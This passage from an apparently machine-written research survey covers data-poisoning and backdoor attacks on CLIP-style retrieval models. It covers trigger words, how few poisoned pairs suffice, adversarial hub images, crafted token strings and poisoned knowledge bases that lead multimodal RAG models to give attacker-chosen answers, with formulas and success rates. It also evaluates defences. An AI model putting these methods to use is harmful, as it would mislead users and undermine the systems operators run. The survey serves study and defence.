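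The backdoor also worked on ordinary photographs. Xiang and colleagues searched 5,000 MS-COCO images, 250 of which showed aeroplanes, with 200 queries about cars and other vehicles. The trigger raised the share of queries with an aeroplane in the first five results from 0% to 100%, and an aeroplane came first for 52.5%. In another test, CLIP chose one picture from each of 500 groups of six that an unpoisoned image generator had produced in advance. It chose the aeroplane in 24.8% of the groups normally and in all of them with the backdoor.

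Xiang and colleagues also trained a version in which only the image encoder could change, and it too reached a Hit@1 of 1.000 on CIFAR-10, so the perfect score does not prove that the text encoder is responsible. The trigger slightly changes a sentence's embedding even in a clean text encoder, so an image encoder could probably learn to place aeroplanes near the changed embedding. As in Yang and colleagues' frozen-encoder tests, changing either encoder alone was enough for the attack to work.

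In a harder test, Xiang and colleagues used the trigger to reorder fixed lists of candidates. Training the text encoder raised Hit@1 by 96.5 percentage points, training both encoders raised it by 99 points, and training only the image encoder raised it by 21.5. A text encoder can therefore carry much of the damage when an attacker designs it to, though ordinary training on false captions might not produce the same result.

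### Poisoned images and captions in older retrieval models

An earlier study, *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), compared poisoned images with poisoned captions in supervised retrieval models, which learn to group images and texts that share a category label. It altered 5% of the training data and gave the altered items a label of the attacker's choice. CLIP doesn't learn from such labels, so these results are weak evidence about poisoned CLIP models.

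BadCM hides its trigger in the parts of an image or caption that matter most for matching the two. To find these parts in an image, it covers one object at a time and uses CLIP to measure how similar the rest of the picture is to its caption. A low similarity means the covered object was important. A second network then makes small changes to the most important regions, so that the picture looks normal but CLIP's image encoder encodes it like one with a visible patch.

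For captions, the program finds important words in the same way and replaces them with plausible alternatives. It chooses words that bring the caption's embedding close to that of a version full of rare trigger words. In one example, "animal" became "bull" and "field" became "courtyard". The new sentence is fluent but no longer means quite the same thing.

The table compares BadCM with BadNets, a simpler method that uses a visible patch in images or an odd word such as "bb" in text. The score is a targeted version of mean average precision over the first 5,000 results. It is high when items with the attacker's label fill the top of the ranking, so it is not comparable with Hit@K.

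| Poisoned side | Query and results | Dataset | BadCM | Visible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Image to text | NUS-WIDE | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Images | Image to text | MS-COCO | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| Images | Image to text | IAPR-TC | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Captions | Text to image | MS-COCO | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Captions | Text to image | IAPR-TC | 61.3 | 75.0 |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. Whether poisoning images or captions worked better depended on the trigger. With BadCM's hidden triggers, poisoned images scored six to seven points higher than poisoned captions on the two datasets where both were tested, but with visible triggers, poisoned captions scored about seven points higher. This may be because a strong signal is harder to hide in a few replaced words than in thousands of pixels.

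Zhang and colleagues don't report how a clean model scores on the attack measure. Some labels are common, so a clean model would return many items with those labels anyway. They averaged the results over five randomly chosen target labels, but without a clean baseline it is unclear how much of a score like 71.6 comes from the attack.

In addition, the tests used poisoned images only to search for text and poisoned captions only to search for images. A higher score for images could therefore mean either that images are easier to poison or that these models retrieve text more reliably than images, regardless of the attack.

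## How few poisoned pairs are enough

BadCM altered 5% of the training data, or one item in 20. Attacks on CLIP have worked with much smaller shares, from about one pair in 400 down to one in a million. The table separates attacks that target a single image, target a whole class, or use a trigger, because each requires the model to learn something different. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published dataset sizes and rates.

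| Kind | Study and data | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Rate | What is redirected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Yang and colleagues, Flickr-PASCAL | ≈161,000 | 125 | 0.08% | Sheep captions to one aeroplane photo | Hit@10 0.968 |
| Single image | Yang and colleagues, MS-COCO | ≈591,000 | 1,420 | 0.24% | Boat captions to one dog photo | Hit@10 0.784 |
| Single image | Yao and colleagues, CC3M | 1 million | 35 per photo | 0.0035% per photo | One photo to a false category name | Hit@1 0.958 |
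| Single image | Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | One photo to a false category name | Hit@1 about 0.40 |
| Whole class | Yang and colleagues, Flickr-PASCAL | ≈161,000 | ≈48 | 0.03% | Sheep captions to aeroplane photos | MinRank about 6 |
| Whole class | Yang and colleagues, Flickr-PASCAL | ≈161,000 | 125 | 0.08% | Sheep captions to aeroplane photos | Hit@10 0.936, MinRank 2.2 |
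| Whole class | Yang and colleagues, Flickr-PASCAL, one caption per image | ≈32,000 | ≈25 | 0.08% | Sheep captions to aeroplane photos | Hit@10 0.944, MinRank 2.9 |
| Whole class | Yang and colleagues, MS-COCO | ≈591,000 | 1,420 | 0.24% | Boat captions to dog photos | Hit@10 0.516, MinRank 15.3 |
| Trigger | Yao and colleagues, CC3M | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | Any query with "zx" to boat photos | Hit@1 0.927, Hit@10 1.000 |
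| Trigger | Yao and colleagues, YFCC | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | Any query with "zx" to boat photos | Hit@1 0.706, Hit@10 0.961 |
| Trigger | Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | ≈300 | 0.01% | Any photo with a patch to a false category name | Hit@1 about 0.50 |
| Trigger | BadCM by Zhang and colleagues, MS-COCO | under 123,287 | under 6,200 | 5% | Items with a hidden trigger to the attacker's label | Targeted average precision 65.0 (text queries), 71.6 (image queries) |

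The three rows that end in a category name are classification results, so they count as image-to-text retrieval only in the limited sense described earlier. BadCM's is the only figure in the table for image queries over a gallery of ordinary captions, and its poisoning rate is about 20 times the next highest.

### Redirecting one concept with about 48 pairs

Yang and colleagues repeated their class attack at several poisoning rates, and on both datasets it grew stronger as the rate rose. On Flickr-PASCAL, a rate of 0.03% brought MinRank down to about 6. If their ranks start at 0, the highest-ranked aeroplane image came about seventh out of 500. With the original CLIP, it came around fiftieth to eightieth.

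Flickr30k has 158,915 pairs and half of PASCAL adds about 2,500, so 0.03% of the training data is roughly 48 pairs. That is about 10 photographs with five captions each, which one person could post in an afternoon. The training data also had 125 correct pairs about sheep, so the poisoned pairs did not have to outnumber the correct ones.

Even fewer poisoned pairs can be enough. When the researchers kept only one caption per image, the training set shrank to about 32,000 pairs, of which only about 25 would have been false at the usual rate of 0.08%. The attack still worked about as well. The number of correct pairs counteracting the false ones had also fallen to a fifth.

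### How often the model sees a false pair

At a rate of 0.08%, a batch of 128 pairs contains 0.1 false pairs on average, so only about one training step in ten includes one. That is about 120 of the 1,260 steps in a full pass through Flickr-PASCAL. At 0.03%, it is about one step in 26. The model trains only on clean pairs in the other steps, and this evidently does not undo the attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model after each epoch and found the attack effective after one or two, when the model had trained on each false pair only once or twice. With further training, the results fluctuated, but the attack didn't get consistently stronger or weaker. This may be partly because the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to a tenth of that by the end, so the early epochs changed the model most.

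Results are similar when a model is trained from scratch. Yao and colleagues found that their trigger attacks on CC3M passed a Hit@1 of 40% within two or three epochs, so stopping training early is unlikely to prevent the attack.

### Captions per image and samples per trigger

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of false pairs while keeping the training set at a million pairs. For a single photograph, the success rate levelled off at 35 captions on both CC3M and YFCC, so an attacker would gain little by writing more.

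Trigger attacks on CC3M needed 50 to 75 poisoned samples to push both Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%. Attacks on YFCC needed more, 75 for the word trigger and 250 for the sentence trigger. Yao and colleagues suggest that YFCC's noisier captions make it harder for the model to form the false association. Noisy data may therefore protect a model slightly while reducing its ordinary accuracy, which was only 11% for the unpoisoned YFCC model.

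Where the trigger is placed also affects how many poisoned samples an attack needs. Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on their poisoned images, either in the same corner each time or in random places. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, the patch had a clear effect in a fixed corner but almost none when placed randomly. Above about 300 poisoned images, random placement worked better.

### A fixed rate is not a fixed number

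Most experiments on dataset size keep the poisoning rate constant, so they add more false pairs as the dataset grows. They therefore don't show how well an attacker's 125 false pairs would work if the victim collected ten times as much clean data.

Yang and colleagues compared the full MS-COCO training set with random halves and quarters of each class, all with 0.24% false pairs, and found no relation between dataset size and the strength of the attack. The full set had 1,420 false pairs, so the half had about 710 and the quarter about 355. Correct boat pairs shrank in the same proportion, so the ratio of false to correct pairs did not change.

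If only the poisoning rate matters in fine-tuning, a fixed number of false pairs should have less effect as the clean data grows. For example, 125 pairs in a dataset of about 420,000 would be no more effective than 48 in Flickr-PASCAL. Nobody has tested this prediction for queries without a trigger.

Carlini and Terzis held the number of poisoned images fixed for their patch trigger while training models on between 50,000 and 3 million pairs. They measured how much more similar the image encoder's embeddings were for two patched images than for two normal ones. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about the same at every dataset size. With 75, it was stable up to a million pairs but weaker at two and three million. They infer that a larger dataset doesn't weaken the attack as long as the attacker has inserted enough poisoned samples.

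Their results also fit a different explanation, in which the attack depends on the rate but stops improving above a certain level. The 300 images never made up less than 0.01% of the data. The 75 images still worked when they made up 0.0075% of a million pairs, but began to fail at 0.00375% of two million. A threshold between these two rates would explain all of these results. A test with 300 images in 12 million pairs could distinguish the two explanations, but Carlini and Terzis considered larger datasets too expensive. Training one model took about 100 hours of GPU time on CC3M and 600 on YFCC.

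Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of false pairs matters as well. At a constant rate, their attacks became much more successful as the dataset and the number of false pairs grew, then levelled off. But a model trained from scratch on a small dataset also takes fewer steps and learns less overall, so having fewer false pairs may not be the only reason the attacks on small datasets were weak. Yang and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because their models had learned to match images and text before the experiment began.

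### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Large web datasets already contain many wrong pairs. *Negative Pre-aware for Noisy Cross-modal Matching* (Zhang, Li and Ye, 2023) puts the share in Conceptual Captions at 3% to 20%, which would be 90,000 to 600,000 of the 3 million pairs in CC3M. Yet adding three deliberately wrong pairs gave a chosen image the wrong label in 40% of attempts.

To study accidental mismatches, researchers usually take a clean dataset and scramble part of it. *Disentangled Noisy Correspondence Learning* (2024) describes two common methods: shuffling a set share of the images, or picking a share of the images and permuting their captions. Zhang, Li and Ye fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30k with different shares of mismatched pairs, then searched a test set of 1,000 images and their captions. The table gives the recall for correct items, in per cent.

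| Mismatched pairs | Text to image, Recall@1 | Text to image, Recall@10 | Image to text, Recall@1 | Image to text, Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.9 | 96.0 | 86.2 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 66.0 | 93.5 | 82.3 | 98.3 |
| 40% | 59.4 | 90.9 | 76.2 | 96.5 |
| 60% | 52.1 | 87.4 | 66.3 | 93.0 |

Randomly mismatching 20% of the pairs, or about 29,800, lowered Recall@10 for text queries by only 2.5 points. The sheep attack used 125 wrong pairs in a training set made up mostly of the same photographs, and it put an aeroplane in the first ten results for 94% of sheep captions. The two scores measure different things, correct items in the first case and targets in the second. But the random mismatches made every search slightly worse, while the attack's repeated mismatches redirected one kind of search and barely affected the rest.

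Random mismatches between captions and images rarely repeat the same wrong pairing. Suppose one caption in 1,000 is about sheep and one image in 1,000 shows an aeroplane (both figures are invented). Among 29,800 random mismatches, the expected number of sheep captions attached to aeroplane images is 0.03, so there would probably be none, whereas the attacker supplies 125 such pairs.

The linear model of Nakada and colleagues makes the argument more precise. With the simplest loss, training follows this table of associations between image features $x_i$ and text features $y_i$:

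$$
S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})^{\top}
$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the $n$ training pairs. If an image has a randomly chosen caption, $y_i-\bar{y}$ is zero on average, so the pair adds nothing systematic to $S$. Replacing a share $\rho$ of the captions at random therefore multiplies all the true associations by about $1-\rho$, which leaves the order of the search results roughly the same.

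The noise left by $m$ independent random errors grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. If the attacker attaches sheep captions to aeroplane images $m$ times, every pair adds nearly the same product to $S$, and the total grows with $m$. By this rough measure, 125 repeated errors shift $S$ in one direction about as much as the noise from 15,600 random ones (125 squared). Nakada and colleagues prove their result only for independent errors, so the comparison with repeated errors extends their formula beyond what they proved.

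Wrong pairs harm deep networks more than the linear model, as the fall in Recall@1 from 72.9% to 52.1% shows. Zhang, Li and Ye argue that networks eventually memorise wrong pairs, and that each memorised pair makes it harder to fit correct pairs with similar images or texts. Some older retrieval models in their comparison failed almost completely. SAF's text-to-image Recall@10, for example, fell from 88.0% on clean data to 2.3% with 60% mismatches.

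Even CLIP can perform poorly after fine-tuning on mismatched pairs. *Cross-modal Active Complementary Learning with Self-refining Correspondence* (2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked the correct MS-COCO image first for 30.4% of text queries before fine-tuning and 14.8% after fine-tuning with 20% mismatches. The comparison has no model fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the drop may have come from other causes, such as poor training settings.

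### Why the rates are hard to compare

The first table's rates of 0.01% for a trigger attack and 0.08% for a class attack don't measure their relative efficiency, because the studies trained their models differently. Yao and colleagues trained from scratch, while Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model in which most correct pairs already produced little gradient. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs and the others for 10, so Carlini and Terzis's models were trained on each false pair three times as often.

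The size of the gallery and the number of targets matter just as much. By chance, at least one of Flickr-PASCAL's 25 aeroplanes would reach the top ten in about 40% of searches, but a single dog photograph in the MS-COCO gallery would do so in only 0.26%. The same Hit@10 therefore indicates a much stronger attack on MS-COCO.

A rate also doesn't show how many correct pairs compete with the false ones. That competition may be why the "person" class was hard to attack. If Flickr30k contains unlabelled sheep, the sheep attack overcame more correct pairs than the 125 counted.

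Even experiments with the same rate, dataset and concepts can disagree, as Ishmam and Thomas's much stronger repeat of the boat-to-dog attack shows.

### The largest tests so far

These retrieval experiments used at most about 591,000 pairs for fine-tuning and a million for training from scratch. Carlini and Terzis used up to 15 million pairs in their classification experiments. CLIP's original training set had 400 million pairs, about 27 times as many as the largest classification experiment and 400 times as many as the largest retrieval experiment.

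Larger models may be easier to backdoor. In the patch experiments, Carlini and Terzis never managed to plant the backdoor in a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters the attack sometimes worked, and with 30 million it worked every time.

If an attack needs the same proportion of false pairs in a dataset of 400 million, an attacker would need about 400 to match the three-pair attack on a single image, and about 120,000 to match the 0.03% attack on sheep searches. If the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset, 48 might be enough. The experiments so far can't narrow this range.

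## Poisoning the searched collection instead of the training data

An attacker who can add items to the gallery may need to add only one, regardless of the size of the encoders' training set. The attacker crafts an image or text that a clean encoder will embed close to the target queries.

### From natural hubs to adversarial ones

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few items, called hubs, usually end up close to far more queries than the rest. Hubs arise by accident and make search results worse, because the system returns them for unrelated queries. Zhang and colleagues create such items on purpose, the adversarial hubs mentioned earlier as an example of gallery poisoning.

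The attacker starts with any image $x$, such as an advertisement, and a sample of $n$ likely queries. The text encoder $g$ turns each query $q_i$ into a vector of length one, and the attacker averages these vectors:

$$
c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(q_i)
$$

The attacker then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that brings the image's embedding as close as possible to this average:

$$
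\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)
$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, and the condition under the maximum limits the change in each colour value to at most $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues set this limit to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the advertisement still looks like the same advertisement. They find the change with projected gradient descent. The program calculates which pixel changes would raise the similarity, takes a small step in that direction, and trims any change beyond the limit. It repeats this 1,000 times.

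The attacker loses nothing by averaging the queries first. If $h$ is the finished image's embedding, scaled to length one, its average similarity to the sample queries is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\cdot g(q_i)=h\cdot c=\|c\|\cos(h,c)
$$

Moving the image towards the average vector therefore raises its average similarity to the queries in proportion. The formula also implies that no item can have an average similarity above $\|c\|$, the length of the average vector. This limit is high when the queries point in similar directions and low when they are scattered.

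### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on MS-COCO, using a gallery of 5,000 images and 25,000 captions as queries. Their main encoder was ImageBind, which places images, text, audio and other kinds of input in one space. They built each hub from a random gallery image and 100 random captions, and repeated the test with 100 different hubs.

On average, the hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. An ordinary image ranks first for about five, because there are five captions for every image. The table gives the results for four encoders as percentages.

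| Encoder | Hub, Hit@1 | Hub, Hit@10 | Correct image, Recall@1 before | Correct image, Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 99.0 | 48.4 | 10.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4 | 98.9 | 48.5 | 11.3 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 1.4 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 87.5 | 18.8 | 8.8 |

The correct image usually dropped from first place but stayed in the top ten. With ImageBind, Recall@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, since one hub takes up one position. A user would see an unrelated picture at the top and normal results below it. An attacker who uploaded ten different hubs could probably fill much of the first page, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one at a time.

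The hub is less likely to rank first when the correct image fits its caption unusually well. The ImageBind hub missed first place for 14.9% of captions, and the correct image ranked first for 10.9% of all captions. So when the hub missed first place, the correct image took it nearly three quarters of the time, compared with about half the time in the clean gallery.

The attack does not need large pixel changes or many sample queries. Halving the limit on pixel changes lowered Hit@1 to 62.8%, while quadrupling it raised Hit@1 only to 91.5%. Using more than 100 sample captions helped little. When Zhang and colleagues aimed the attack at the single most central caption instead of an average, Hit@1 dropped to 11.8%, probably because even a very typical caption includes details of one particular scene, which averaging cancels out.

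### Why a hub can beat the correct image

The hub exploits the gap between a dual encoder's image and text embeddings. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity is 0.219 between random captions, 0.292 between random images, and only 0.014 between a random image and a caption. Even an image and its own caption average just 0.311.

The captions therefore form a fairly compact group, and normal images all lie some way from it. The centre of the group has an average similarity of 0.454 to the captions, which is the maximum possible, $\|c\|$ in the formula above. The hub reaches 0.392, or 86% of that maximum. On average, the hub is closer to a caption on any subject than a correct image is to its own caption.

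If this explanation is right, hubs should be weaker when the queries are also images, because the competing items then come from the same region as the query. Zhang and colleagues found this in a search for bird photographs with a gallery of 200 images. The ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries but reached the top ten for 87.7%, compared with about 5% for a random order. Searching within one kind of data therefore weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

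### Hubs aimed at one concept

An attacker who wants to capture only searches for cars can average only queries about cars. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing these queries. In the first, they picked 100 words for visible things and, for each word, used every caption that contained it. In the second, they clustered the 25,000 captions by their embeddings into 1,000 groups of about 25 captions with related meanings. "Mountain climbing" and "camping" could fall in the same group even though they share no words.

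Hubs aimed at a cluster ranked first for 100% of the cluster's captions. Hubs aimed at a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing that word and in the top ten for 61.7%. The researchers appear to have built and tested each hub on the same captions, so the 100% figure doesn't show how well a hub would rank for new captions.

The score for words is also strangely low. A universal hub ranks first for 85% of all captions, so it presumably does well on most captions about cars. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why a hub made specifically for those captions, by the same method, does so much worse.

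The hubs' side effects differ just as much. Word-based hubs ranked first for only 0.2% of unrelated queries, while cluster-based hubs did so for 8.6%. That is about 2,150 of the test captions, although the attacker was targeting about 25. Zhang and colleagues consider this a modest side effect, but it is about 20 times as many captions as the strongest natural hub captured. An operator who counted how often each image ranked first would quickly spot such a hub.

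### Unknown models and unknown queries

The attacker who built all these hubs had the encoder's weights. To test an attacker without those weights, Zhang and colleagues built universal hubs using three of their four models and tried them on the fourth.

| Model under attack | Hub, Hit@1 | Hub, Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% |
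| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The two successes are practically one result, because ImageBind extends the OpenCLIP ViT model and keeps its core image encoder. An attacker who optimises a hub on either model has practically optimised it on the other. On the remaining two models, the hub did only slightly better than the 0.02% expected by chance, so the test gives no evidence that a universal hub can transfer between architectures.

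An attacker might still guess the right encoder, since many systems reuse the same few public models. Zhang and colleagues tried this on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses a version of CLIP whose weights they did not have. In a gallery of about 200 items, a hub made with OpenCLIP ranked first for 7.5% of image queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

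An attacker who can submit images to the encoder and see the results doesn't need a similar model. The attacker's program makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to the average query. After 100,000 submissions, the hub reached the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions, depending on the model, and ranked first for at most 5%. The method worked on all four models, including the two that resisted transfer.

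The attacker may also have to guess what people search for. Zhang and colleagues built hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on MS-COCO queries.

| Source of the sample queries | Universal hub, Hit@1 | Universal hub, Hit@10 | Cluster-based hub, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video descriptions (MSR-VTT) | 35.8% | 76.8% | 91.1% |
| Sound descriptions (AudioCaps) | 10.6% | 41.9% | 96.7% |
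| Bird descriptions (CUB-200) | 4.8% | 23.0% | 71.6% |

Universal hubs performed much worse when built from unsuitable samples, but cluster-based hubs did not. This is better evidence for concept attacks than the earlier 100% result, because the hubs came from one set of captions and the test queries from another. The test still somewhat favours the attacker, because the researchers clustered both sets of captions together and so tested each hub only on queries that already resembled its samples.

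Word-based hubs ranked first for 67.1% of matching queries with the video descriptions and 58.9% with the sound descriptions. Both figures are about twice the 28.6% for an attacker who had the real queries. The tests covered different words, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the higher scores are another reason not to rely on the 28.6% figure.

### Querybank normalisation

Search engineers already had a remedy for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether it also stops adversarial ones. Querybank normalisation uses a stored collection, or bank, of typical queries. The system lists the gallery items that appear among the top results for at least one of them. When a user's query comes in and the closest item is on this list, the system replaces the ordinary similarity $s(q,x)$ between the query $q$ and each item $x$ with

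$$
s'(q,x)=\frac{e^{\,\beta s(q,x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\,\beta s(b_k,x)}}
$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_K$ are the $K$ bank queries most similar to the item, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item close to many bank queries has a large denominator, so its score falls.

As an invented example, suppose $\beta$ is 20 and $K$ is 10. A universal hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to all ten bank queries, so its new score is 1/10, or 0.1. The correct image has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and to one bank query, and 0.05 to the other nine. Its new score is 0.95, so it now ranks above the hub.

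The correction depends on which queries are in the bank. Suppose the user asks about a subject that no bank query covers, and a hub is aimed at that subject. If the hub has a similarity of 0.40 to the user's query but only 0.15 to its ten closest bank queries, it scores 14.8. The correct image, with similarities of 0.31 and 0.10, scores 6.7 and still ranks below the hub.

The results on MS-COCO with ImageBind follow this pattern:

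| Hub | Test queries | Hit@1 without defence | Hit@1 with defence | Hit@10 without defence | Hit@10 with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | Containing the word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster-based | In the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

The defence nearly eliminates universal hubs and slightly improves ordinary search, raising Recall@1 on the clean gallery from 48.4% to 49.9%. It hardly affects hubs aimed at one concept. For cluster-based hubs it may help the attacker, because it removes nearly all the unrelated searches in which the hub came first, and those were the searches most likely to reveal the hub.

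A bank with more queries about the targeted concept might catch these hubs, but the operator doesn't know which concept an attacker will choose. Covering everything users might ask could take millions of queries or more, and the system would have to compare each new upload with them. If it updates its records only periodically, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version over 100 times faster because it keeps only part of the bank. Against this version, the universal hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

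The operator could instead alter every image before embedding it, for example by compressing or blurring it, to try to destroy the attacker's pixel changes. On clean galleries, such alterations lowered Recall@1 by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker accounted for them while building the hub, the hub still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

### Crafted captions for image queries

Zhang and colleagues made hubs only from images and sounds. When a search starts with an image and returns text, the attacker has to craft a caption instead. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens, the words and word fragments that the encoder reads.

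*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides the planted text into two parts. One part carries the attacker's message, and the other is a short string of tokens that serves only to bring the text close to a chosen query. The attacker needs only the encoder's outputs, not its weights.

To find the string, the program keeps a table of probabilities for every token at every position, and all tokens start out equally likely. In each round, it draws 5,000 random strings, attaches them to the message and measures how similar each resulting text is to the query. It then takes the best fifth and updates the table:

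$$
p_i(v)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,p_i(v)+\alpha\,\hat{p}_i(v)
$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, $\hat{p}_i(v)$ is the token's share of that position among the best strings, and $\alpha$ is 0.55. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each starting with a probability of 0.00002. If a token fills the first position in one of the 1,000 best strings, its probability there rises to about 0.00056, or 28 times the starting value. After 30 rounds, the table concentrates on strings that work well.

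Chang and colleagues developed the method for text queries, where it took about 150,000 encoder calls and cost as little as $0.21 per query on a commercial service. In a smaller test, they used MS-COCO photographs as queries to search 25,000 captions with an OpenCLIP model.

| Added tokens | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

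Chang and colleagues call the measure recall, but it counts how often the search returns the planted text. With two added tokens, the planted text reached the first five results for 40% of the photographs, and with five added tokens it always came first. This is some of the most direct evidence that an attacker can control image-to-text search over a large gallery of ordinary captions, and the attack did not change the model.

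But the test used only 20 photographs, so the 40% is eight photographs, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 85%. The attacker also seems to have prepared the text for a photograph known in advance. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' image hubs captured thousands of captions that the attacker had never seen. No comparable test shows whether one crafted caption could capture new photographs of a subject such as sheep.

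Chang and colleagues suggest that the attack is so easy because photographs have low similarity even to their correct captions, so the planted text needs only a modest similarity to the query to outrank them. Their results for text queries fit this explanation, since the attack failed more often when the collection already held several documents that closely matched the query.

An operator might try to filter out the odd strings by their high perplexity. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 154, compared with 47 for normal ones. Repeating the planted text once in the same document reduced its perplexity to 14, because repetition is easy to predict. A filter based only on high perplexity would then score the planted documents as more natural than the normal ones.

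### Knowledge bases that feed a generating model

In the attacks described so far, a person looks at the results and may notice that the first one is absurd. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the results go to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The searched collection, usually called a knowledge base, may consist of images with captions. For an attack to succeed, the retriever must return the planted entry, and the model must then take its answer from that entry.

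Two studies seem to disagree about how to poison the searched collection. In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that a false caption works only if the attacker also supplies a false image. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) succeeded by changing only the image. The image matters mainly because the systems under attack search by image.

In Ha and colleagues' system, the user types a question, and CLIP first searches the knowledge base by comparing the question with the images, not the captions. To create a poisoned entry for a question, the attacker uses GPT-4 to write a wrong answer and a caption supporting it, and an image generator to make a matching picture. For example, if the question is what colour dress someone wore and the correct answer is black, the new entry shows and describes a white dress. In a stronger version, the attacker also adjusts the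 picture's pixels to bring it closer to the question, as in an adversarial hub but for a single query.

The table gives the results for 125 questions when the system passes one entry to the model. Without an attack, the model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly.

| Planted entry | Retriever returns it | Model gives the attacker's answer | Model gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption, blank image | 0.0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
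| False caption, original image | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| False caption, generated image | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| False caption, generated image with adjusted pixels | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

The blank image shows the effect of searching by image most clearly. CLIP never processes the caption, so the retriever never returns the entry, however well the caption fits the question.

What the retriever reads can't explain the second row. There, the planted entry has the same image as the genuine one, and the retriever picks it nearly half the time. The table in Ha and colleagues' paper shows that the genuine entry's retrieval rate fell from 83.2% to 48.0%, although they write that this attack did not degrade retrieval. Still, the model gave the attacker's answer no more often than when the retriever never returned the planted entry. Ha and colleagues describe the model as receiving both image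 and caption, so it probably relied on the true image rather than the false caption.

Some of their tests add a second stage, in which another model chooses the best of the first five results. When this model received only the images, it chose the entry with the original image and false caption for 38.4% of questions. When it also received the captions, it chose that entry for 28.0%. Adding captions had the opposite effect on the entry with adjusted pixels, which the model chose for 74.4% of questions, up from 60.8%. A caption can therefore affect the choice at a stage that uses it, but in this system the image has to get the entry into the first five results.

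Ha and colleagues also tried to disrupt every question at once with images much like universal hubs. Five such images reduced the retrieval rate of genuine entries on the same benchmark to 1.6%. But they optimised the images on all the test questions, so the result is weaker evidence about new questions than Zhang and colleagues' test with 100 captions out of 25,000.

These general-purpose images transferred poorly to other encoders, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results. The pictures made for individual questions transferred well from CLIP to OpenCLIP and to SigLIP, a similar dual encoder. This makes sense because a picture of a white dress is already similar to a question about a dress in any competent encoder, and the pixel adjustments only increase that similarity.

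### Changing only the image

Liang and colleagues attack two kinds of system. The first compares the question with the images directly. In the second, a model writes a caption for each image in advance, and the retriever compares the question with these captions. Both then pass only the image to the model that answers. Neither system uses captions supplied with the images, so an attacker's caption would have no effect. In the second system, an attacker who controls an image also influences the caption that the model writes for it.

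The attacker starts with a genuine picture that answers the question and changes only the detail that gives the answer. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker can edit the foot and leave the rest of the bird alone. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a third step checks whether the result supports the wrong answer. The retriever still matches the edited picture to a search for a rooster. A caption written without knowledge of the question will probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the false detail stays out of the text and takes effect only when the final model uses the picture to answer the question.

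Liang and colleagues planted 1,260 such images, one at a time, in knowledge bases of 30,000 photographs. The attacker knew nothing about the system's models. The system returned the image and gave the attacker's answer for 40% to 65% of questions, depending on the models and the collection. When a model could answer a question correctly without retrieval, the edited image changed its answer to the attacker's 62% of the time on average.

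Colour changes worked best, succeeding in 87% of cases when the model received the image, while changes to the layout or the number of objects succeeded in only 54% to 58%. This may be because the models are worse at counting and spatial relations, so they sometimes miss the false detail.

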